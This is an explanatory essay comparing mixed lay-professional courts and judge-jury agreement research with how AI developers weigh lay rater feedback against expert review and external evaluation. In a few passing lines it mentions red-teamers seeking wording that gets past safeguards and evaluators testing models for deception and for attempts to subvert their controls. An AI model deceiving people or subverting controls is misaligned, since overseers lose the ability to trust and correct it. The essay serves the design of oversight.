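# What mixed lay and professional tribunals reveal about combining crowd and expert oversight of AI

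## What are mixed tribunals, and where do lay and expert judgments enter AI oversight?

In a mixed tribunal, or mixed court, professional judges and ordinary citizens hear, deliberate on and decide cases together. The citizens, called lay judges, do not judge for a living, and most have no legal training. Much of continental Europe uses mixed tribunals to try serious crimes. For half a century, researchers have measured how often the two groups agree, who gives way when they don't, and what kinds of questions they disagree on.

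Companies that build AI systems also combine lay and expert judgment. They train chatbots on the choices of people with no special knowledge, and they ask clinicians, security researchers and outside testing organisations to check the result. This raises the questions of how much weight each group should get and who should settle disagreements between them. Courts have a long record of dealing with these questions. Whether that record applies to AI depends on how similar the two settings are, so this section describes both.

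### Four ways to use citizens in court

Close to two-thirds of the world's countries rely on lay people for at least some criminal decisions, according to Hans, Diamond and colleagues (2024), in *Judgment by Peers*. The forms of lay participation differ mainly in how close lay people are to a professional judge when they decide.

Jurors decide the facts on their own, apart from the professional judge who presides and rules on law and procedure. The court usually draws them at random from the local population for a single case, with up to twelve on a jury in the United States. The American jury is the form most people picture, though American defendants usually waive their right to one and most cases end in plea bargains. *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union* (Machura, Kutnjak Ivković and Hans, 2023) found criminal juries in only five of the 27 member states.

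They found mixed tribunals in the criminal courts of eighteen (Austria and Sweden have both forms) and in the civil courts of sixteen. The running example here is the German *Schöffengericht*, the mixed tribunal of the lower criminal courts, which *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal* (Machura, 2016) describes in detail. One professional judge and two lay judges, called *Schöffen*, hear cases with a likely sentence of two to four years in prison. According to a count published in 2013, mixed tribunals heard about 11% of criminal cases at that level of court.

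A judge typically first decides from the file whether the case should go to trial. On the day of the hearing, the presiding judge gives the two Schöffen a short introduction in chambers, though some get no explanation. The presiding judge introduces most of the evidence and questions witnesses first, and the Schöffen may also ask questions. All three then withdraw and decide together on guilt, law, procedure and sentence, each with an equal vote. They usually talk until everyone seems to agree rather than hold a formal vote.

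In criminal cases the Schöffen do not normally see the file, so of the three judges on the bench, only the professional arrives prepared. The Schöffen soon gain experience, though, because they serve for five years and typically sit four to eight days a year, often hearing more than one case in a day. Germany has about 60,000 lay judges in its criminal courts and well over 100,000 in all.

Other countries use different proportions. In *Juries, Lay Judges, and Mixed Courts*, Kutnjak Ivković, Diamond and colleagues report that Japan, which introduced its mixed tribunals in 2009, seats six citizens with three professional judges, while the Argentine province of Córdoba seats eight with three. The distinction between a jury and a mixed tribunal is not always clear. Since 2016, Belgium's twelve jurors have deliberated on guilt with three professional judges who do not vote, and Machura and colleagues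 classify this arrangement as a mixed court.

Lay magistrates go further than either, since they decide cases alone or in small groups without a professional judge. England and Wales rely on them heavily. Hans and colleagues give a 2005 figure of about 98% of all criminal cases there, but it combines lay magistrates with professional district judges, so it does not show how many cases lay people decide. Unlike jurors, lay magistrates volunteer, and they have been required to train since the 1960s. About forty American states have a similar office, the justice of the peace.

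South Korea has the clearest example of an advisory jury, whose verdict the judge need not follow. Lawmakers chose this compromise partly because the constitution gives defendants a right to trial by a judge, and partly because of early doubts about jurors' competence. If the jurors cannot agree unanimously, they must consult the presiding judge, and can then decide by majority. Cyprus has a similar arrangement on a small scale, with representatives of employers, employees, landlords and tenants sitting on certain tribunals in a purely advisory role.

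### Which citizens, and what for

Lay judges sit on the bench for different reasons, and Machura distinguishes three kinds. Some represent society at large. The ordinary Schöffe is one of these, and is valuable partly because he or she stands outside the institution that shaped the professional judge's habits. Others bring practical expertise. People with experience of education sit in German juvenile courts, and people from business sit in commercial ones. A commercial lay judge is "lay" only in law, and may know more about the matter in dispute than anyone else in the room. In Norway, the professional judge can appoint expert lay judges to complex cases of economic crime.

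The remaining kind represents an interest. In German labour courts, half of the lay judges come from the employers' side and half from the workers'. The arrangement relies on balance between the two sides, since nobody expects the individual judges to be neutral in background. The categories overlap in practice, because an employers' representative is often a personnel manager and a workers' representative may have had union training in labour law.

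One argument for mixed tribunals is that they improve fact-finding. A group with varied backgrounds knows more about how people live than one judge does, and its members have to give reasons and test one another's reading of the evidence. Germany also has an economic reason to use them. The state cannot afford several professional judges for every moderately serious case, and two lay judges are an affordable way to get a discussion. Some professionals think well of the result. An experienced German judge cited by Machura held that Schöffen (lay judges) are no less qualified than professionals to establish the facts and set a punishment within the legal limits, and that professionals are better only at applying the letter of the law to the case.

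Another argument is that whether a threat was serious, or how much blame a frightened driver deserves, is partly a moral question, and career judges are a narrow group to rely on for the answer. The last argument is legitimacy, since people may accept a verdict more readily, and trust the courts more, if citizens helped decide it. That hope has driven recent reforms. In each of the newer systems that Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues survey, including those of Japan, South Korea, Spain and Argentina, the proposal to bring in lay people grew out of public dissatisfaction with courts run by professionals.

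Who should be recruited depends on which of these arguments matters most. If the main aim is to get the facts right in a fraud case, the bench should include an accountant. But every seat given to an accountant makes the bench less representative of the public, which weakens its claim to reflect community values and its legitimacy. AI developers face the same choice when they decide whose opinions to collect.

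### How lay judgment enters AI development

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next words in an enormous body of text. This gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge, but no particular tendency to be helpful or safe. Developers instill much of that tendency by asking people which answers they like, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes its simplest form in four steps.

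Lay judgment enters AI oversight when raters compare answers. Suppose someone has asked a chatbot whether two common painkillers are safe together. A lay rater, often a paid worker with no medical training, reads two answers and picks the better one. The question, the two answers and the choice make up one record of preference data. If several raters judge the same pair, the developer then combines their choices, for instance by majority.

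The third step turns the records into a reward model, a second AI model whose only job is to give any answer a score. In a common version, training adjusts the scores so that they reproduce the raters' choices through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean an even chance that a rater will prefer A. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only differences count; a score of 10 means nothing by itself. The reward model can now stand in for the raters on questions that no rater has ever seen. In the last step the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards whatever scores well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the preference data directly, but they rest on the same human choices.

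Lay people also judge models after release. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can use the clicks to monitor a model or train the next one. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, also use pairwise comparison. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes, and the site uses the votes to rank the models. The ranking gives developers a reason to build models that visitors will vote for, even though it does not itself train a model.

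Coyne argues that developers rarely say what standing raters' opinions have, and offers three possibilities. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Under *evidence*, raters supply independent information, either about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or about what the community believes, such as whether most people would find the answer offensive. Under *authority*, a representative group of raters has some right to settle how the system behaves, much as a small legislature would, and the designers should comply even where they disagree.

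Evidence and authority correspond closely to the reasons for having lay judges. Fact-finding concerns evidence about the case, the appeal to community values largely concerns evidence about the public, and legitimacy concerns authority. Extension has no respectable counterpart in court, since a Schöffe who tried to guess what the presiding judge would have decided would add nothing to the bench. Yet some developers check their raters against reference answers written by their own staff, which Coyne regards as a clear sign of extension. A company that selects raters this way cannot also claim that they speak for the public.

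### How expert review enters

Expert review, in which people with relevant training assess an AI system, takes several forms. Specialist graders do similar work to lay raters, but in their own field. A pharmacist, for example, might mark the painkiller answers against a list of points that a safe answer must contain. Red-teamers try to make a system misbehave. They pose as malicious users, look for wording that gets past the safeguards, and report what worked so that the developer can fix the problem or decide that the model is not ready.

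Outside evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models with some independence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that the American and British government AI safety institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, had tested its model o3. They tested early checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model during development, and launch candidates. The subjects of outside tests for GPT-5 included deception, cyberattack and help with laboratory biology, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

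Such testing often came late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators frequently saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company might already have been using it internally for a long time. METR partly overcame this problem for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models.

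In the autumn of 2026, two companies gave evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which publishes its own results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) noted that the team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over their reports. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive material.

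METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. Replying for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said it could not hand over the full text and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

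OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce takes no payment and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

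Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the scheme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The criticism looks fair based on the published terms.

An embedded evaluator can read much of the internal evidence about a model but cannot always quote it, and has no vote on the model's release. A Schöffe, the lay judge in a German court, does vote, but without access to the case file. The terms that Transluce lists cover access and publication, and leave the decision to release a model with OpenAI. The evaluator's power is therefore closer to that of a Korean advisory jury than to that of a judge, although evaluators have more relevant training than jurors.

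In the Schöffengericht, the professional judge both has the legal training and runs the proceedings. In AI development, expert reviewers have the professional training, while the developer's staff run the process by choosing the raters, writing the instructions and combining the answers. The table below therefore separates the two roles. The comparison has yet to be tested, and unlike lay and professional judges, lay raters and experts do not normally deliberate together.

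| Role in court | Nearest role in AI oversight | Ground for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Juror, or lay judge who represents society | Lay rater or user | Judges without special training; may stand for a wider public |
| Lay judge with practical expertise | Specialist grader | Knows the subject matter from outside the institution |
| Lay judge who represents an interest | No settled counterpart | Would speak for a group that the system affects |
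| Professional judge, as trained decider | Expert reviewer | Applies professional standards to the case |
| Professional judge, as presider | Developer's staff | Controls the information, the questions and the procedure |
| Advisory jury | Outside evaluator | Reaches a finding that the decider may set aside |

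## How often do juries and judges reach the same verdict?

In a mixed tribunal, lay and professional judges discuss the case before they decide, so the result rarely reveals what either group would have decided alone. Jury trials make the comparison easier because the judge and the jurors watch the same witnesses, but the jurors reach their verdict by themselves. If the judge writes down the verdict he or she would have reached, researchers can compare it with the jury's. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the two verdicts match.

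### Why conviction rates are a poor guide

Juries and judges usually hear different cases, so comparing their conviction rates can mislead. In *What Difference Does a Jury Make?*, Hans (2012) gives the example of Vichy France, where conviction rates rose after a mixed court replaced the all-citizen jury. Hans warns against concluding that juries are lenient, because legal doctrine, procedure and the choice of cases for trial can all change at the same time. In Japan, the conviction rate stayed at about 99% after citizens joined the bench in 2009, but prosecutors were bringing only strong cases to the new courts, which could have hidden a real difference between citizens and judges.

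South Korea has a current dispute over jury trials for sex offences. The newspaper 이데일리 (Edaily), in *성범죄자 유리한 국민참여재판…무죄선고 일반 재판의 10배* (2026), put the acquittal rate in these trials at ten times the rate in ordinary trials, and some serving judges want courts to keep such cases away from juries as far as possible. But Korean defendants get a jury only if they ask for one, and the court can refuse, sometimes because the complainant objects. Han and Park's *Citizen Participation in Criminal Trials of Korea* reports that from 2008 to 2011, juries heard 99 of some 8,280 eligible cases of violent sex crime (about 1.2%) and 209 of 3,237 eligible homicide cases (about 6.5%). Defendants who expect a jury to help them have the most reason to ask for one, so the 99 cases are unlikely to be typical. Acquittal rates could therefore differ widely even if jurors and judges thought exactly alike.

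Korean judges also give the final verdict in both kinds of trial, since the jury only advises. Across all offences in those four years, they acquitted on the main charges in 8.4% of jury trials, against 3.3% of trials before a panel of judges alone. The gap may come from the kinds of cases that reached juries, from the juries' influence on the judges, or from both. To separate these explanations, researchers need the jury's and the judges' views of the same case, which the totals don't provide.

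### The American studies

For *The American Jury* (1966), the lawyer Harry Kalven and the social scientist Hans Zeisel had 555 judges in 47 states and the District of Columbia fill in questionnaires on 3,576 criminal trials from 1954, 1955 and 1958. For each trial, the judge described the case, reported the jury's verdict, and said how he would have decided without a jury.

Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated part of the study in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), using data from 2000 and 2001. The National Center for State Courts had gathered the data to study hung juries (those that cannot agree on a verdict). The data covered serious criminal trials, excluding death-penalty cases, in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington DC and Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix.

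Court staff gave the judge a questionnaire once the jurors had left to deliberate. The judge was asked to answer the first part, which included his or her own verdict, before the jury came back, and the second part afterwards. The order matters because knowing the jury's verdict may influence the judge's answer. Lawyers and 3,626 jurors also filled in questionnaires. Critics had objected that Kalven and Zeisel relied mainly on judges for their information about juries.

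| | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | Eisenberg and colleagues, 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would convict, jury convicts | 64% | 62% |
| Judge would acquit, jury acquits | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| **Agreement rate** | **78%** | **75%** |
| Trials | 3,576 | 318 |

The overall agreement rate hardly changed in almost half a century, and the three-point difference is small enough to be due to chance. It is a little surprising that juries and judges didn't come to disagree more often, because juries had become more representative of their communities since the 1950s, while judges, though also more varied than before, still came from a much narrower group.

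Both columns depend on how Kalven and Zeisel treated hung juries. They counted each one as half a conviction and half an acquittal. In *The Hung Jury*, Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues traced this rule to one experienced prosecutor, who estimated that about half of these cases had the same practical result as an acquittal. The rule also counts every hung jury as half an agreement with the judge, whichever verdict the judge favored. Kalven and Zeisel defended this by arguing that only some of the jurors disagreed with the judge.

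Other ways of counting give different results. Juries hung in 5.5% of the 1950s trials and 8.8% of the later ones. Counting hung juries as disagreements with the judge lowers the agreement rates to about 75% and 70%, while excluding them gives about 80% and 77%. A stricter measure also requires any convictions to be on the same charge, since a defendant may face several. By that measure, the 1950s rate was about 70%, with hung juries counted as disagreements.

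Even so, when judge and jury disagreed, the judge was usually the one who would have convicted. In both studies, the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted in 19% of all trials, while the reverse happened in only 3% of trials in the 1950s and 6% in 2000–2001. Eisenberg and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the imbalance. Looking only at the disagreements, they found that a split this lopsided would have a probability below one in ten thousand if both kinds were equally common. Judges would have convicted in about 81% of the later trials, and juries convicted in about 68%. Hans reports that, after controlling for features of the case and the jurors, having a judge decide raised the likelihood of conviction by about 12%.

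The imbalance shrank between the studies. The jury was harsher than the judge in 14% of disagreements in the 1950s and 24% in 2000–2001, a change that chance is unlikely to explain.

The averages also hide large differences between courts. For the 290 trials in the later study that ended in a verdict, the results in the four courts were as follows.

| Site | Both convict | Both acquit | Only judge would convict | Only jury convicts | Agreement rate |
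|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maricopa County | 56 | 14 | 3 | 6 | 89% |
| Los Angeles | 52 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| Bronx | 36 | 9 | 16 | 7 | 66% |
| Washington DC | 42 | 7 | 25 | 2 | 64% |

Judge and jury almost always agreed in two of the courts, but disagreed in about one case in three in the other two. In Maricopa County juries were, if anything, harsher than judges, though nine disagreements are too few to be sure. Washington supplied 25 of the 51 cases in which only the judge would have convicted. Without Washington, there were 26 such cases and 14 in which only the jury convicted, a much less lopsided split than the national one. Kalven and Zeisel did not publish agreement rates for each court, but Eisenberg and colleagues suspect that agreement varied similarly between courts in that older study.

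### Korea, Argentina and civil juries

Agreement rates in South Korea are higher. *Judge‐Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2013) covers all the jury trials of the system's first three years, 2008 to 2010, which numbered 321 according to the court statistics in Han and Park's article. Judge and jury agreed in 91.4% of the trials, on conviction in 70.3% and on acquittal in 21.1%. Only the judge convicted in 7.4%, and only the jury would have convicted in 1.2%. These figures imply that judges acquitted in about 22% of trials, far more than the 8.4% that Han and Park give for 2008 to 2011, so the two studies presumably count acquittals differently.

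Their agreement rates are still close. Han and Park included 2011, which gave them 574 trials, and found agreement in 90.6%. In 50 of the 54 disagreements, the jury acquitted and the judge convicted. Such cases rose only from 8.0% of jury trials in 2010 to 9.5% in 2011. Han and Park describe a sharp rise because the count went from 13 to 24, but the number of jury trials also grew, from 162 to 253.

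The journalist 신 (Shin) reported a longer official series, covering 2008 to 2016, which a member of parliament had obtained from Korea's Supreme Court. Agreement averaged 93.1% over the nine years, rising from 87.5% in the first to 92.5% in the last. It also varied between courts. Judge and jury agreed in all 66 trials in Cheongju and in 137 of 161 (85.1%) in Daejeon. *사건유형과 쟁점에 따른 배심원과 법원의 판단* examined 160 Korean judgments from 2008 to 2022 in which jury and court differed, and the jury was still usually the one that wanted to acquit, whatever the offence or the point in dispute.

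Researchers have also begun to study juries in Argentina. In *El jurado neuquino*, Porterie, Romano and Hans (2021) looked at trials in the province of Neuquén, including how complex they were and how well jurors understood the evidence. The project began as a joint effort with the province's highest court (Porterie and colleagues, preliminary report, 2017).

For American civil juries, which decide private disputes such as injury claims, Eisenberg and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72%. The figure comes from a local study that Kalven and Zeisel described in an appendix, where the highest local rate for criminal cases was 89%. The civil figure needs care because a judge and jury can agree that a defendant is liable but differ widely on how much the defendant should pay.

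### What could distort the agreement rate

In the American studies, the judge's verdict is a hypothetical one given on a questionnaire. A judge who had to pass sentence might hesitate more to convict. If so, the studies overstate how often judges would convict where juries acquit, and true agreement is higher. Judges might also be stricter in a real trial, which would have the opposite effect. Korea offers a partial check, since the judge's verdict there is real. Korean judges also convicted where juries acquitted more often than the reverse, by 50 to 4, so the questionnaire cannot fully explain the imbalance.

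Hans points out that lawyers may choose different evidence and arguments for a judge than for jurors. The American judges were asked how they would have decided without a jury, but the cases they saw had been presented to jurors. Their answers are therefore good evidence of how a professional sees a jury trial, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a country abolished juries. The 2000–2001 data also lack a hypothetical verdict in 79 cases. If judges tended to skip the cases they found difficult, the published agreement rate is too high.

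Judges took part voluntarily, which may have raised or lowered the measured rate of agreement. Hans says that Kalven and Zeisel wrote to thousands of judges, and 555 took part. Judges who respected juries may have been more likely to reply and also to agree with them, though this is a guess. For the later study, the researchers needed busy courts that would cooperate, and they picked Los Angeles and Washington partly because of concern about hung juries there. In Maricopa County, some judges briefly believed that they should report only trials in which the jury hung. The choice of courts and this misunderstanding probably raised the share of hung juries in the study, and so lowered agreement under any method that counts them as full or partial disagreements.

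Plea bargaining has a larger effect. Defendants facing overwhelming evidence have a strong reason to plead guilty, and prosecutors seldom take very weak cases to trial. The trials that remain therefore include a disproportionate share of arguable cases, which divide judges and juries. In the later study, judge and jury agreed in 97 of 113 trials (86%) where the judge rated the prosecution's evidence as strong, but in 104 of 149 (70%) where the judge rated it as middling. If every prosecution went to trial, the agreement rate would probably be well above 75%.

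The same process makes it hard to compare courts. Eisenberg and colleagues imagine that Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting. Prosecutors and defence lawyers would take that into account when they bargained, so the Bronx would try a different mix of cases from Los Angeles. Its agreement rate could then be lower even if its judges and jurors were no further apart in outlook. The mix of offences also affects the rate. In Korea, according to *사건유형과 쟁점에 따른 배심원과 법원의 판단*, homicide cases were underrepresented among the disagreements and assault cases overrepresented, so a court that tries many assaults is likely to have a lower agreement rate for that reason alone. Comparing judge and jury on the same case avoids this problem within a court, but not between courts.

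AI developers would have this problem if they sent experts only the answers on which lay raters were divided. They would learn little from those answers about how often experts and lay raters agree on ordinary ones, and could overestimate how much the two groups disagree.

The high Korean figures have a different weakness, because the two verdicts are not independent. The judge knows the jury's decision before ruling and may go along with it in a doubtful case. Shin reads the perfect record in Cheongju as a sign of how much the judges there trust their juries. If Shin is right, the figure is partly a measure of deference. The judge can also influence the jury, since a divided jury consults the judge, who gives an assessment of the evidence, according to the Supreme Court of Korea. Both influences push agreement up, but it is not possible to tell from the published rates by how much. An expert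 reviewer who sees the lay raters' scores before scoring is in much the same position as the Korean judge.

Korean juries also sit in cases where the defendant has confessed, because they advise on the sentence. The defendant had confessed in 167 of Han and Park's 574 trials, and most of those presumably left little to disagree about. If all 54 disagreements arose in the other 407 trials, agreement in contested cases was about 87%. That is higher than the American average, though slightly below the rates in Los Angeles and Maricopa County. The comparison is rough, because the American judges gave their answers without knowing the verdict.

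## What does an agreement rate say about who is right?

American judges and juries reach the same verdict in roughly three out of four trials. But two deciders who convict most defendants will agree most of the time whatever the evidence, and even when they agree, both may be wrong. Simple arithmetic can correct for chance agreement, but shared error is harder to deal with because in most trials nobody ever learns the correct verdict.

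### Agreement by chance

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, left out trials with hung juries. In the remaining trials, judge and jury agreed in about 80% of Kalven and Zeisel's cases and 77% of those from 2000–2001. He then calculated how often they would have agreed if each had convicted at random, at their own usual rate.

In the 1950s trials, judges would have convicted 83.5% of the defendants, and juries did convict 67.9%. If judge and jury had each chosen verdicts at random at those rates, both would have convicted in 0.835 × 0.679 = 56.7% of trials and both would have acquitted in 0.165 × 0.321 = 5.3%, so they would have agreed in 62% of trials. The same calculation for the later trials also gives 62%.

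Kappa expresses how much of the remaining room for agreement the two deciders used:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the 1950s trials this is (0.798 − 0.620) / (1 − 0.620) = 0.47, and for the later ones it is 0.38. Both values are only fair to poor on the scale Spencer cites.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one answer is much more common than the other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on testing AI programming tools, gives the example of two raters who agree on 90 of 100 items but pass nearly everything, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Their kappa is only 0.44. *ragR* (2026), which describes software for checking AI answers, recommends reading kappa alongside Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that allows for less chance agreement when one answer dominates. For the same verdicts in the 1950s trials, AC1 is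 about 0.68 and kappa is 0.47.

The problem is likely to arise in AI safety checks, where most answers may be harmless. Suppose lay raters and experts agree that 98 answers out of 100 are harmless, and each group flags a different one of the other two. Their kappa is about zero. The sample has too few harmful answers to show whether the groups would recognise the same ones, so the low kappa doesn't mean that either group was careless.

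A high kappa can mislead as well. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examined how the online comments that AI systems flag relate to depth in a conversation. Even a labeller that matched the reference labels with a kappa of 0.9 could have got the direction of this pattern wrong in five of the seven populations studied. A few disagreements can reverse the pattern if they all fall in the same place.

Neither coefficient measures accuracy. A judge and a jury who shared every prejudice would have a kappa of 1.

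### From agreement to accuracy

When judge and jury reach opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement limits how accurate both can be. At 77% agreement, at least 23% of trials contain an error, and the less accurate of the two must be wrong in at least half of these. Spencer uses this reasoning in a follow-up paper, *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (2007), to show that the less accurate decider was right in at most 88.5% of the later trials. The argument assumes only that every case has a correct verdict.

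Spencer's main estimate assumes more. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with the same probability, p, and that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. They agree when both are right, with probability p², or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)². So

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = 2p² − 2p + 1,

and solving for p gives

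p = ½(1 ± √(2 × agreement − 1)).

For 77% agreement, the square root is √0.54, or about 0.73, so p is either 87% or 13%. Both fit the data equally well, because a judge and jury who were usually wrong would agree as often as a pair who were usually right. Spencer takes the higher value, which is 87% for the later trials and 89% for those of the 1950s.

An accuracy of 87% would mean that judge and jury were both right in about 75% of trials and both wrong in about 2%. The 2% figure is doubtful because it assumes that their errors are independent. Judge and jury watch the same witnesses, so both may believe an eyewitness who confidently identifies the wrong man, and a case that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. Shared mistakes raise the agreement rate without making either more accurate, so the formula overestimates accuracy.

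Spencer calculated how much the formula overestimates jury accuracy. If shared evidence and shared difficulty add 6.5 percentage points to agreement, the estimate falls from 87% to 82%. If they add 11.5 points, it falls to 78%. The formula also overestimates jury accuracy if judges are more accurate than juries. With a gap of five points, the estimates are about 84% for juries and 89% for judges. The formula could underestimate jury accuracy if juries tended to react against a judge's visible preference, but Spencer thinks this is the exception.

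Adding more deciders would not necessarily solve the problem. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a related result for groups of AI agents that sort items for a human expert. If the agents all rely on the same underlying picture of each item, no statistic calculated from their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. Adding agents of the same kind doesn't help, because they all miss whatever the shared picture leaves out. In a courtroom, the shared picture is the evidence, so twelve more jurors would hear the same mistaken eyewitness.

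### Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals

A single accuracy figure combines two very different mistakes, convicting an innocent person and freeing a guilty one. To estimate them separately, Spencer also used the judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence from the 2000–2001 data, which he grouped as weak, medium or strong. With two verdicts and three evidence levels each, the judge and jury could produce 36 combinations. Spencer fitted a model in which each defendant is in fact guilty or not guilty, which is not observed, and looked for the error rates that best explained how often each combination occurred. In his preferred version, about 28% of the defendants were not guilty.

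| Estimate for the trials of 2000–2001 | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 83% | 88% |
| Share of not-guilty defendants convicted | 25% | 37% |
| Share of guilty defendants acquitted | 14% | 2% |
| Wrongful convictions per 100 trials | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Wrongful acquittals per 100 trials | 9.8 | 1.3 |

Judges appear slightly more accurate than juries overall, though the five-point gap is no larger than its standard error. They would also have convicted more innocent people, so which group did better depends on how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal. If both errors are equally bad, the judges did better, with about 12 errors per 100 trials against the juries' 17. The juries did better if a wrongful conviction is more than two and a half times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. They therefore did better by the standard of the eighteenth-century jurist William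 Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

The estimates are fragile. Leaving out five trials in which jurors rated the evidence as weak but convicted anyway lowers the share of not-guilty defendants convicted by juries from 25% to 17%. Gastwirth and Sinclair, whose earlier analysis Spencer reports, estimated that share at about 1%, using burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s and assuming that error rates were the same for both crimes. Their margin of error was wide and the trials were different, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But a range from 1% to 25% gives little support for quoting a single number. Spencer called his estimates "no basis for action other than future studies".

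It is also unclear what the hidden state represents. A verdict can be correct because it matches what the defendant did or what the prosecution proved. A jury that acquits a guilty person on weak evidence is wrong by the first standard but right by the second. Judges and juries are both supposed to acquit when the evidence is weak, so a model built from their agreement probably captures a mixture of the two standards.

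### The same arithmetic for AI labels

The calculation works for any yes-or-no label, such as whether a chatbot's medical answer is safe. Suppose lay raters and experts agree on 70% of answers. If the two groups are equally accurate and make independent errors, each is right ½(1 + √0.4) ≈ 82% of the time.

Developers would normally expect the experts to be more accurate. With independent errors, the formula for unequal accuracies p and q is

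2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If experts are 95% accurate, the same 70% agreement rate gives 0.4 = 0.9 × (2q − 1), so lay accuracy, q, is about 72%, much lower than under the earlier assumption.

Independence is doubtful here too, because a fluent, confident answer with a hidden mistake may fool both groups. The table shows how much the result depends on the developer's assumptions.

| Assumption, given 70% agreement | Implied lay accuracy |
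|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, independent errors | 82% |
| Equal accuracy, shared errors add 5 points to agreement | 77% |
| Equal accuracy, shared errors add 10 points | 72% |
| Experts 95% accurate, independent errors | 72% |
| Experts 95% accurate, lay raters repeat every expert error | 65% |
| Experts 95% accurate, lay raters repeat no expert error | 75% |

The last two rows show the limits on lay accuracy when experts are 95% accurate. If experts were never wrong, lay accuracy would equal the agreement rate. If they are wrong on 5% of answers, lay accuracy can be at most five points above or below that rate, however the two groups' errors are related. Measuring expert accuracy therefore narrows the estimate of lay accuracy more than collecting another thousand comparisons between experts and lay raters.

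A third rater also helps. For courts, Spencer suggests that a retired judge could watch the trial. If lay raters agreed with each of two expert panels on 70% of answers, and the panels agreed with each other on 82%, the only above-chance accuracies that would fit, assuming independent errors, are 75% for the lay raters and 90% for each panel.

But experts who trained similarly may make the same mistakes. If shared errors account for 8 of those 82 points, the panels are only about 85% accurate and the lay raters about 79%. Errors shared within a profession would make its members look more accurate than they are and everyone else look less accurate than they are.

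Developers who use an AI model as a rater face a stronger form of this problem, since asking one model the same question several times tends to reproduce its errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives a method for jointly estimating the error rates and the correlation between repeated ratings. Three ratings per item are too few, and four can leave two solutions that fit equally well, but five are enough. Even with five, the ratings alone cannot confirm that the hidden category the method finds is the truth rather than a shared bias, a limit that Chang and Zhang point out for methods of this kind.

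### Are professionals the right standard?

The 95% figure for the experts needs a basis. The easiest method is to treat the professional's answer as correct by definition. In the later American trials, that would make the judges 100% accurate and the juries 77%. No jury could ever be more accurate than a judge, because every disagreement would count as the jury's mistake.

Robbennolt (2005), in *Evaluating Juries by Comparison to Judges*, reviewed research that directly compares judges and jurors. In a comment on that review, *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, MacCoun (2005) argued that such comparisons show whether the two groups differ but not which performs better. He allowed a possible exception for narrow legal technicalities, where the judge's view can reasonably serve as the standard.

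Judges know the law, have seen many trials, and sometimes see evidence that the jury does not. These are good reasons to expect judges to be more accurate on average and to give them a higher estimated accuracy, as Spencer does, but they do not justify setting it at 100%. Competence can also come from sources other than training. Ellsworth, in *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, concedes that few defenders of the jury would rate the average juror as highly as the average judge. She attributes the jury's competence to its numbers, its discussion and its range of experience, none of which a judge sitting alone can supply.

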